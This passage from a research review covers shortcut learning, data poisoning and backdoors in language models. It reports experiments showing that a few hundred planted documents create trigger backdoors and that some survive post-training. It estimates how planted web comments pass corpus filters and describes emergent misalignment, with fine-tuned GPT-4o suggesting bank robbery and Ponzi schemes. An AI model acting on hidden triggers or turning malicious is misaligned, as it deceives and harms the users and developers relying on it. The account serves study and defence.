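The team also tested existing models on a sentiment task. When they used synonyms and switched from sentence patterns classed as familiar to other patterns, accuracy fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they couldn't confirm that the model had been trained on the dataset. They classed a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some drop on the other patterns was likely for any model sensitive to wording. They also found that changing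 the sentence pattern can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Whether larger or pretrained models rely on shortcuts less

Two studies from 2020 appear to disagree about the effect of model size. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained image classifiers on two datasets. The task was to recognise blond hair in one, with gender as the cue, and to tell waterbirds from landbirds in the other, with the background as the cue. They gave each group (a combination of label and cue) equal total weight in the loss, so the few blond men counted as much as the many blonde women. They then measured the highest error rate of any group.

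For hair colour, this worst-group error was 25.6% in the smallest network and over 60% in large networks that fitted all their training data, even though their average error was lower. A large network can use the cue for most examples and memorise the exceptions, but a small network can't fit the heavily weighted counterexamples while relying on the cue, so it has to use the core feature.

This doesn't show that larger models generally rely more on cues. Without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every model size. In simulated data where the cue was right only half the time, larger models did better than smaller ones.

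Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In MultiNLI, the training set, a second sentence whose words all appear in the first usually follows from it. Only 727 of the 393,000 training examples (about 0.2%) are clear counterexamples. They tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to make this cue unreliable. For instance, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply that the manager saw the tourists.

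A BERT model trained from random weights scored 49.9% on HANS, which is chance. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and a pretrained model about three times its size scored 71.4%. RoBERTa-large, which has the same architecture as the larger model but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

To find out why, Tu and colleagues removed training pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models were near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from these counterexamples, which they still needed.

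The models also learned late from the counterexamples. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI questions levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. In the logistic example, too, the model fits the majority first and the exceptions later. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off would miss much of the improvement on HANS.

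Pretraining helped much less with a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The training set of 364,000 pairs has 247 counterexamples in which the questions share all their words but differ in meaning. On a test made of such pairs, pretrained models scored 36% to 43%, compared with 41% for BERT trained from random weights. These pairs are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Even when trained directly on nearly 12,000 of them, the models struggled to reach 90%, though they quickly reached 100% on HANS. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

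HANS may exaggerate the models' reliance on shared words. In the talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) reported that a BERT model got 12.9% of the HANS counterexamples right but 82.5% of those drawn from MultiNLI. The model may have failed on HANS partly because the sentence structures were unfamiliar.

The two studies are compatible, since they differ in training objective, architecture and task. Pretraining alone can't explain the different results, because the bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues also used features from a pretrained network. Memory capacity can't explain them either, because BERT also eventually fitted its counterexamples almost perfectly, yet it generalised from them. A plausible explanation, which neither study tested directly, is that language pretraining had made sentence structure more available, so that learning the rule took less change to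 the model than memorising the exceptions.

### Evidence from newer models

Recent results do not clearly show that size alone solves the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares LLaMA models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. On one instruction-following task, with the spurious feature at its 90% level, the largest model scored highest under one training method, lowest under another and in between under a third.

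*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced unwanted behaviour in Tülu 3, an open model, to accidental cues in its fine-tuning data. In about 250 training examples, the prompt contains a false claim about an invention, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects it. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training on fewer of these examples, or on more examples of true claims, reduced the error.

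A model can also come to rely on formatting. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. In that dataset, 65% of the answers use a software package that the finished model can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the package 50% more often. It often invented the package's output, and its accuracy fell. This behavior persisted after later reinforcement learning on mathematics.

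Murray and colleagues also found similar behaviour in leading commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. The team found these cases with a program that searches for failures, so the results show that the failures exist but not how often users meet them. These models' training data isn't public, so the link to particular cues is an inference.

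Writing out intermediate steps doesn't necessarily keep a model from relying on a spurious signal. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted signals in models' written reasoning that agreed with the answer during training, such as whether the final answer appeared at an odd or even position. When the signals later stopped agreeing with the answer, the models' predictions frequently followed the signals. A model whose design hid the signal from each step was much more stable.

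### When the examples in a prompt fit two rules

The same ambiguity can arise in a prompt, where the model's weights don't change. For example, if every positive film review in the prompt ends with an exclamation mark and no negative review does, the labels fit both a rule about opinion and a rule about punctuation. A new review, "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", would be negative under the first rule and positive under the second.

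He reported tests of this kind on two versions of GPT-3, using cues such as punctuation and short phrases that perfectly predicted the label in the prompt. GPT-3 was more accurate on reviews where the cue agreed with the right answer than on reviews where it didn't, so it had partly followed the cue. The gap was smaller when the labels were the words "Positive" and "Negative" instead of 1 and 0, perhaps because the words indicate which rule the user intends. It also shrank when the cue was rarer and less reliable, and when the prompt contained 32 examples instead of 8. These were preliminary results on models that are now several generations old.

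*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested newer models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights. Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples, which either fitted several rules or pointed more clearly to one. On both tasks, accuracy was higher with the clearer examples, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples. This suggests that the choice of examples can matter more in longer prompts, since adding examples that fit the same rules does little to separate those rules. The comparison measures how often the models gave the intended answer, so it doesn't show which rule they followed when they were wrong.

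## Whether clean data dilutes a rare association

Adding clean data to a corpus lowers the share of bad examples but not their count, so it helps only if learning depends on the share. The one-weight classifier suggests that this depends on whether the added data contains the cue.

### What the one-weight rule predicts

In that classifier, an example without the cue leaves the cue's weight unchanged, while a counterexample pushes it back. Suppose that the cue appears with label 1 in a examples and with label 0 in b counterexamples, and that p is the model's predicted probability of label 1 when the cue is present. If the learning rate is small, one pass through the data changes the weight by about

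learning rate × [a(1 − p) − bp].

The weight stops moving when the bracket is zero, which happens at

p = a / (a + b).

This formula does not include the total number of training examples. The predicted probability settles at the fraction of the cue's occurrences that contain the association, rather than the fraction of all training examples that do.

The table below compares 250 planted documents in a corpus of 1 million documents with the same number in a corpus of 100 million. In the first two rows, the cue appears only in the planted documents. In the last two, it also appears without the planted association in one of every 400 documents.

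| Documents in the corpus | Planted documents | Honest uses of the cue | Planted share of the corpus | Prediction at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250 | 0 | 0.025% | approaches 100% |
| 100 million | 250 | 0 | 0.00025% | approaches 100% |
| 1 million | 250 | 2,500 | 0.025% | 9.1% |
| 100 million | 250 | 250,000 | 0.00025% | 0.1% |

A hundred times as much clean data doesn't change the prediction if the cue never appears in that data. If it does appear there, more clean data means more counterexamples, and the prediction falls almost in proportion to the planted share. The model therefore predicts that the number of planted examples matters when clean data contains no counterexamples, and that their share matters when it does.

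This simple model leaves out a good deal. A transformer uses the same weights for many cues, so text without the cue can also change the association. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, regardless of the text. OLMo's gains from training on invented facts also faded as it trained on unrelated text.

Forgetting could make the share matter even for an uncontested cue. Suppose that each exposure adds g to the association's strength, that the strength shrinks by a small fraction δ at every step, and that n exposures come at even intervals over T steps. The strength at the end is then about

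g × n × (1 − e^(−δT)) / (δT).

If little of the association fades during the run, δT is close to zero and the strength is g × n, so only the number of exposures matters. If δT is large, the strength is about g × (n/T) / δ, which depends on the number of exposures per step. At a fixed batch size, this means their share of the training data. So for an uncontested cue, whether clean data dilutes the association depends on how fast the model forgets compared with the length of the run.

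### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

The best evidence on uncontested cues comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds examples to training data to change what a model learns. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, an association between a trigger cue and an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Researchers normally choose a trigger that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the clean data has no counterexamples.

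In the largest such experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 transformers from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which meant 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per weight. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

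Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so a model that learned the association would write gibberish after the trigger. The team tested for this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is higher for text that is harder to predict. The team treated an increase of more than 50 as visible breakdown of the text.

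The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

These runs separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the training data fairly well. The smallest model did not learn the association from 100 documents, which made up 0.0014% of its training tokens. The largest model learned it from 250 documents, even though their share of the tokens was only about a ninth as large.

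The models grew along with their corpora, which could have offset a real dilution if larger models learn more per exposure, as the larger OLMo model did. The runs with half and twice the usual data are partial evidence against this. The amount of clean text varied fourfold while the model's size stayed the same, and the backdoor worked about equally well. The backdoors also started working after similar numbers of planted documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

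The result also fits what Chang and colleagues found about forgetting. They estimated that OLMo loses a gain completely after a gap of 3 billion to over 100 billion tokens. In the largest model, the 250 documents came about a billion tokens apart on average, so the model was unlikely to lose one gain completely before the next document arrived.

For the same reason, the constant count may not hold in much larger corpora. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart on average, and by those estimates a model would lose most of what it gained from each one before it saw the next. Larger models may forget more slowly, so the count could still hold, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

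Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and added documents in which the text switched from English to German after a trigger. The share of planted documents ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the success rate depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen.

The one exception was that the model needed more planted documents when they made up a large part of each batch. The team suggests that the number of successive gradient steps matters, since a batch produces only one step however many planted documents it contains. If so, the number of steps that include planted documents matters more than the total number of those documents.

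They also tested whether earlier clean training protects a model. They trained versions of Pythia from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into its 143,000-step pretraining on batches made up entirely of planted documents, all at the same learning rate. All three versions had a high success rate after four batches, so four times as much earlier clean text gave no visible protection.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

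Fine-tuning is a better test in one respect, because the model stays the same while the amount of data changes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For every planted example, the data also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of planted examples needed to create the backdoor.

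The result was the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough for the switch from English to German to succeed more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

The team also searched for a formula relating the success rate to dataset size and the number of planted examples. Under the formula they found for this experiment, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of planted examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. They warn that other formulas fit nearly as well, so the exact form means little.

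The learning rate mattered much more. In the datasets of 1,000 examples, the number needed to exceed 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. The one-weight rule also predicts a rise, though a larger one.

The position of planted examples in Llama's fine-tuning data affected whether the model learned from them, which doesn't fit the simple model. When Souly and colleagues put 20 at the start, Llama learned a backdoor that later clean training didn't completely remove, but when they put 20 at the end, it didn't learn the backdoor. When the planted examples came at the end, Llama also needed fewer of them in a run of 1,000 total examples than in one of 10,000. Clean fine-tuning had apparently made the association harder to learn, although none of the clean examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but an obvious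 possibility is that it involves the weights that a transformer shares between cues.

The figure of 250 also depends on the length and content of the documents. Each contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish after the trigger, so a single document gave the model hundreds of predictions to learn from. Gaber and colleagues put their invented facts in documents of about 20 tokens. Both experiments produced counts in the hundreds, but this may be a coincidence.

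Souly and colleagues tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so their result places the threshold for this behaviour somewhere in that range. They studied only simple behaviours, and their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as acting differently in a particular kind of situation, takes more examples.

### An association about familiar companies

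A planted association may instead concern something the corpus already mentions often. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested such cases with three pairs of competing companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They wrote short questions and answers favouring one company in each pair and mixed them into ordinary web text. They then pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight.

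To measure the effect, they asked 20 new questions about each pair and compared the probabilities of two answers that differed only in which company they favoured. Models trained on clean text preferred the side the planted text favoured 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this preference, averaged over the three pairs. The brackets show the number of planted tokens, calculated from the size of each corpus.

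| Weights | Share of 0.001% | Share of 0.01% | Share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 (26,000) | 9.5 (260,000) | 18.6 (2.6 million) |
| 150 million | 4.7 (60,000) | 16.0 (600,000) | 20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | 6.5 (104,000) | 15.1 (1.0 million) | 19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | 11.1 (284,000) | 17.6 (2.8 million) | 20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 (520,000) | 18.7 (5.2 million) | 19.0 (52 million) |

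Graf and colleagues describe the effect as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at the higher shares. If a fixed share had the same effect while the count grew twentyfold, this would be good evidence that such associations depend on the share rather than the count.

The table supports that reading only at a share of 0.1%, where the effect is close to 20 points at every model size. This looks like a ceiling, since more planted text adds almost nothing. At 0.001%, where the effect is well below that ceiling, it nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest.

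The number of planted tokens predicts the effect better than their share of the training data does. The smallest model at a share of 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% trained on similar numbers of planted tokens, and their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those shares, the two models trained on about 2.6 and 2.8 million planted tokens, and their preferences moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match is looser elsewhere. The 1.3-billion-weight model moved by 11.2 points with 520,000 planted tokens, while the 150-million-weight model moved by 16.0 points with 600,000.

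Model size is again a complication. If larger models respond more strongly to a given share, the effect at 0.001% would grow down the column even if the count had no influence. Separating these explanations would require training models of one size on different amounts of text, as Souly and colleagues did.

The association was probably less contested than it looks, so the result doesn't refute the prediction that the share governs contested associations. Web text mentions Boeing constantly, but most mentions don't compare it with Airbus. An article about a delayed delivery, for example, isn't a counterexample to the claim that Boeing makes better aircraft. The clean models' near-even preferences also suggest that the corpus contained little that favoured either company.

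A better test would keep the number of planted comparisons constant and vary the number of honest comparisons that favour the other company. Counterexamples mattered in other settings, such as Krestnikov's false mathematical rules and Tülu 3's rejection of true claims. But none of the pretraining experiments here varied the number of counterexamples to a planted association while keeping the number of planted examples constant.

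### How much planted text reaches a corpus

These experiments put the planted text directly into the training data. Much of the text planted on the real web would never reach training data, because developers collect only some pages and filter those. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in a public comment would survive. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on live websites, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

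They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Extracting the text from those pages preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of these then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) At this rate, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages.

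The 0.13% is the chance that a single poisoning attempt succeeds, not the share of a corpus that anyone has poisoned. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try to poison every page in the archive to reach that share.

The estimate may also be too high, because a page that shows comments doesn't necessarily accept them from strangers. In the team's count of comment systems, about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Other developers' filters could raise or lower it.

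The content of planted text also matters, because some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When the team tested this, 65.3% of the planted claims about companies survived, but only 1.2% of the nonsense text did. A corpus rewritten this way would lose nearly all documents like those Souly and colleagues used, but keep most plain false statements.

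### Why overall quality follows a different law

Poisoned data can also make a model worse in general, without teaching it any particular association. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the poisoned share ε. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained for the same time, and measured both on clean text. The damage Δ is the relative increase in perplexity:

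Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

In the pretraining runs, Δ was approximately C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and the stage of training. The exponent a was generally not a whole number.

An exponent other than 2 is surprising, because a simple argument gives 2. At the best setting of the weights for clean data, the loss is flat, like the bottom of a bowl. If a small poisoned share moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, the loss rises in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss is smooth enough and has a well-defined minimum, so a different exponent requires some other structure in the data or the training.

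They provide such a structure in a regression model where each example concerns just one of many features and extreme values are fairly common. Training caps these values, and the exponents below assume the best cap. In this model, the effect of poisoning depends on how many clean examples each feature has.

If a feature has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can outweigh them. The share of poisoned data then determines how many features are affected, not how badly. If every feature has many clean examples, they dilute the poison within each feature.

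The exponent is q / (q + 2) in the first case and 2 − 2/q in the second, where a larger q means extreme values are rarer. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage to about a third in the first case and a tenth in the second.

This resembles the one-weight model, in which clean data helps only if it contains the cue. But Δ is measured on clean test text, so we can't use it to calculate how many examples a backdoor needs. If that text doesn't contain the trigger, a backdoor may have no effect on Δ even when it works every time. Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor in Pythia hardly changed its scores on standard benchmarks. Conversely, random junk can raise perplexity without linking any cue to a behaviour.

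Halder and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens, so the count of examples and their share of the data rose together. The power law therefore doesn't show which of the two matters either. Halder and colleagues also present the link between their regression model and real language models as a hypothesis.

### Whether later training removes the association

The cases discussed so far mostly mix clean and planted examples. When the clean data comes after the planted examples instead, training no longer reinforces the association, and the model has more time to forget it.

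After Pythia had learned to switch languages from the planted documents, Souly and colleagues continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The switch's success rate started almost perfect for every arrangement of the planted documents, then fell slowly, at a speed that depended on the arrangement. In one run, it fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as OLMo's gains from invented facts did.

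Clean text also made the association more precise in that run. Just after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes caused the switch too. These errors soon disappeared during clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. A developer who tested the model with similar phrases would therefore have been less likely to notice the backdoor later.

Clean data mixed in with the planted examples had made little difference. But when Llama was fine-tuned on all the planted examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the success rate fell to nearly zero, regardless of the number of planted examples. Both results fit the simple account of forgetting, in which each new exposure restores some of what the model has lost.

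Training directly against the unwanted behaviour took far fewer examples. The team trained the poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers. With at least 100 of these examples, the models switched to German after the trigger less than 30% of the time. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples almost eliminated the switch. These examples oppose the behaviour rather than its link to the trigger, so the one-weight rule would not predict their effect. It seems that a developer can weaken a backdoor in a transformer without knowing the trigger, if they know which behaviour to train against.

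Commercial models go through several stages of training after pretraining, together called post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested how many planted documents a backdoor needs to survive these stages. They added documents to the pretraining data that linked a trigger to a fixed unwanted action, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the action appeared at least once. The table gives their results for a rare trigger with up to 50,000 planted documents.

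| Weights | Pretraining tokens | Planted documents | Share | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
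| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Three further runs with 250 documents and a more ordinary trigger, including one with the 4-billion-weight model, also ended at 0%, so 250 documents were not enough in any of the five runs.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Souly and colleagues measured their backdoors at the end of pretraining, and those backdoors only had to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also used shorter documents, averaging about 200 tokens (estimated from the documents' number and share of the training data), compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Measured in tokens, Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents are therefore closer to the earlier runs with 250.

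Neither the document count nor the share explains the pattern in the table. The same 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, with the highest at the middle share. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs can differ a lot. At a share of 0.1%, or about half a million documents, three runs of the 4-billion-weight model with the rare trigger had success rates between 3.8% and 20.0%.

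With the ordinary trigger, the same model's average at that share rose from 30.2% just after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, which taught it the conversation format used in the tests. The other two stages barely changed the average, which ended at 92.7%. Clean post-training therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor that a model has learned from many documents.

Larger models in these runs were more likely to retain the backdoor. At a share of 0.1% with the ordinary trigger, the success rate after post-training averaged 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three had trained on 100 billion tokens, so the count and the share were the same for each.

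Graf and colleagues found the opposite for preferences between companies. After they fine-tuned their models on clean conversations, the smallest model retained about 40% of the shift it had learned at a share of 0.1%, and the two largest retained less than 15%. Instruction tuning teaches a model how to answer ordinary questions, so it may have changed the preferences directly. The models of Hu and colleagues rarely or never encountered their trigger during clean post-training, so little in that training would have changed their response to it. The two experiments also used different model sizes and measures, so they don't establish which difference caused the opposite results.

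## How a narrow association spreads beyond the cases that taught it

Someone who plants a backdoor usually wants it to stay dormant until the trigger appears, but many associations also change a model's behaviour on inputs unlike those that taught them. Because of this spillover, a few bad examples could do harm in subjects they never mention, where a developer has no reason to look.

Suppose a model trains on a sentence that links joy to the colour vermilion. If the model can complete that sentence, it has memorised it. If it also answers "vermilion" when asked in new words which colour stands for joy, it has generalised usefully. If it says that polluted water is vermilion, its answer is an example of spillover, because the sentence gives no reason to think so.

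How far an association spreads varies a lot. In Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a classifier with a backdoor triggered by one citation of an internet standard also responded to other citations containing the same rare token, but seldom to similar citations without it.

### A strange sentence and the colour of polluted water

The vermilion example comes from *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, in which Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured spillover from single texts. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to create 1,320 short texts, 110 built around each of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts for each keyword range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. One describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by associating joy with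 vermilion.

The team ran a separate experiment for each text. They took a model that was training on other material, either instructions or Wikipedia, and replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. The models were versions of Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and Meta's Llama. Two scores compare the keyword's probability before and after this training:

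memorisation score = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

priming score = average over test phrases of [P_after(keyword | test phrase) / P_before(keyword | test phrase)]

The test phrases share the keyword's theme but are otherwise unrelated to the training text. For "vermilion" they include "The color of polluted water is" and similar phrases about sand and human skin. After training on the hurricane text, one model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the test phrase belonged to another theme, such as countries or jobs.

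The model's answer can stay the same even when the priming score is high. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the score is 100, but the model will still almost never write the word. So Sun and colleagues also sampled ten-token continuations and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often when the score was higher.

Of eight measures available before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability that the model already gave the keyword in the text. The others included the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. Priming usually followed when the keyword's probability was below about 1 in 1,000, with very little above that level. This pattern held across all the model families.

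All 110 texts for a keyword use the same test phrases, so they share the same denominator in the priming ratio. Differences in their scores can only come from what the model learned, so this correlation isn't built into the way the score is calculated.

### Whether surprise produces larger updates

In the one-weight classifier, a surprising keyword causes only a slightly larger first update than a more predictable one, so update size seems to explain little of the effect. The update depends on the error, which is one minus the keyword's predicted probability. That error is 0.99999 for a keyword with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 0.9 for a keyword with a probability of 1 in 10.

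The two cases differ in how long the large updates continue. To reach a probability of one half, the log odds have to rise by 11.5 in the first case and by 2.2 in the second, so learning the surprising text moves the weight about five times as far in total.

If this explained priming, a text's priming score should rise along with its memorisation score. Sun and colleagues found that over the first five gradient steps, the two scores rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. Yet all three models showed more priming from surprising texts, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Sun and colleagues say they still do not understand the mechanism.

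Priming also began quickly. When the team showed the model a text only once every 20 batches, so that it made up one in 160 training examples, the relationship between surprise and priming was already clear after three exposures. Because this relationship is a pattern across many texts, it shows that three exposures can start the spread, but not that they would change a typical answer. The text also made up an eighth of each batch it appeared in, a far larger share than a document has in pretraining.

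The relationship was much weaker when the team put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

### Two ways to reduce priming

The correlation with surprise doesn't establish a cause, because strange texts differ from ordinary ones in other ways. Sun and colleagues tested for one by rewriting texts to make the keyword less surprising while keeping the content. For example, one original text says that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, then introduces "vermilion" as the more accurate name.

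They applied this "stepping-stone" method to the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Texts chosen for their extreme scores might have scored lower on a second run anyway. But two other kinds of rewriting, simple paraphrases and descriptions of the claim's consequences, reduced priming less, so the stepping stones probably caused some of the drop.

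The second method changes the weights instead of the text. After training, the team cancelled the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96% while leaving memorisation largely intact, and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The results were similar in Gemma and Llama.

The team found this method by accident. They had expected the largest changes to be worth keeping, but keeping only the top 15% preserved priming as well as memorisation. The smaller changes apparently suffice for memorisation without causing much priming, though nobody knows why.

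Neither result shows that the model still generalises in useful ways. The memorisation score only tests whether the model predicts the keyword after its original text, so a model could keep a high score and still be unable to use the fact in a new sentence.

### From insecure code to malicious answers

Priming mostly stays within one theme, but fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour much more widely. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

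The rate was 20% on eight questions that the original team selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise from secure code, or from insecure code framed as educational. These controls suggest that the apparent intent of the answers matters more than the flaws, because an educational purpose gives an innocent reason for the flaws. Inoculation prompting, which adds such a reason to the training prompts, can limit the spread.

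Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the result to incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they prepared correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers for any of these subjects, but not after training on the correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

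The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it can occur without existing safety training breaking down.

### Replications and disputes over measurement

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest replication. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The open models trained for one pass over 5,400 examples. The models then had to complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about how the speaker would respond to a betrayal. DeepSeek V3.1 finished that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code.

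GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B did so in both runs, and three others did so in one. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, but size can't be the only factor, because the original study also found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a much smaller model specialised for code.

Training on bad medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, but this is weaker evidence of spillover because some test sentences concern safety and harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes the same problem with a standard question about making money quickly. A model trained to give risky financial advice may answer that question badly just by doing what it learned to do.

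But overlap doesn't explain the whole effect. On prompts outside the training domain, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data.

Small rates of misalignment are harder to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were classed as misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless statements of aesthetic taste, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on harmless statements of scatological taste. Another team had found a rate of 4.0% after training on misaligned code. Either harmless data can also cause misalignment, or the automated judge is counting something other than misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that a loss of ability can look like a change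 in behaviour.

Surface features of the data can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

That finding is a reason for some caution about a result from Wang and colleagues, who trained the misaligned GPT-4o on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each and saw its misalignment score fall to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps, so the repair also spread beyond the subject of the training examples.

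### Whether a broad trait is an easier fit than a narrow rule

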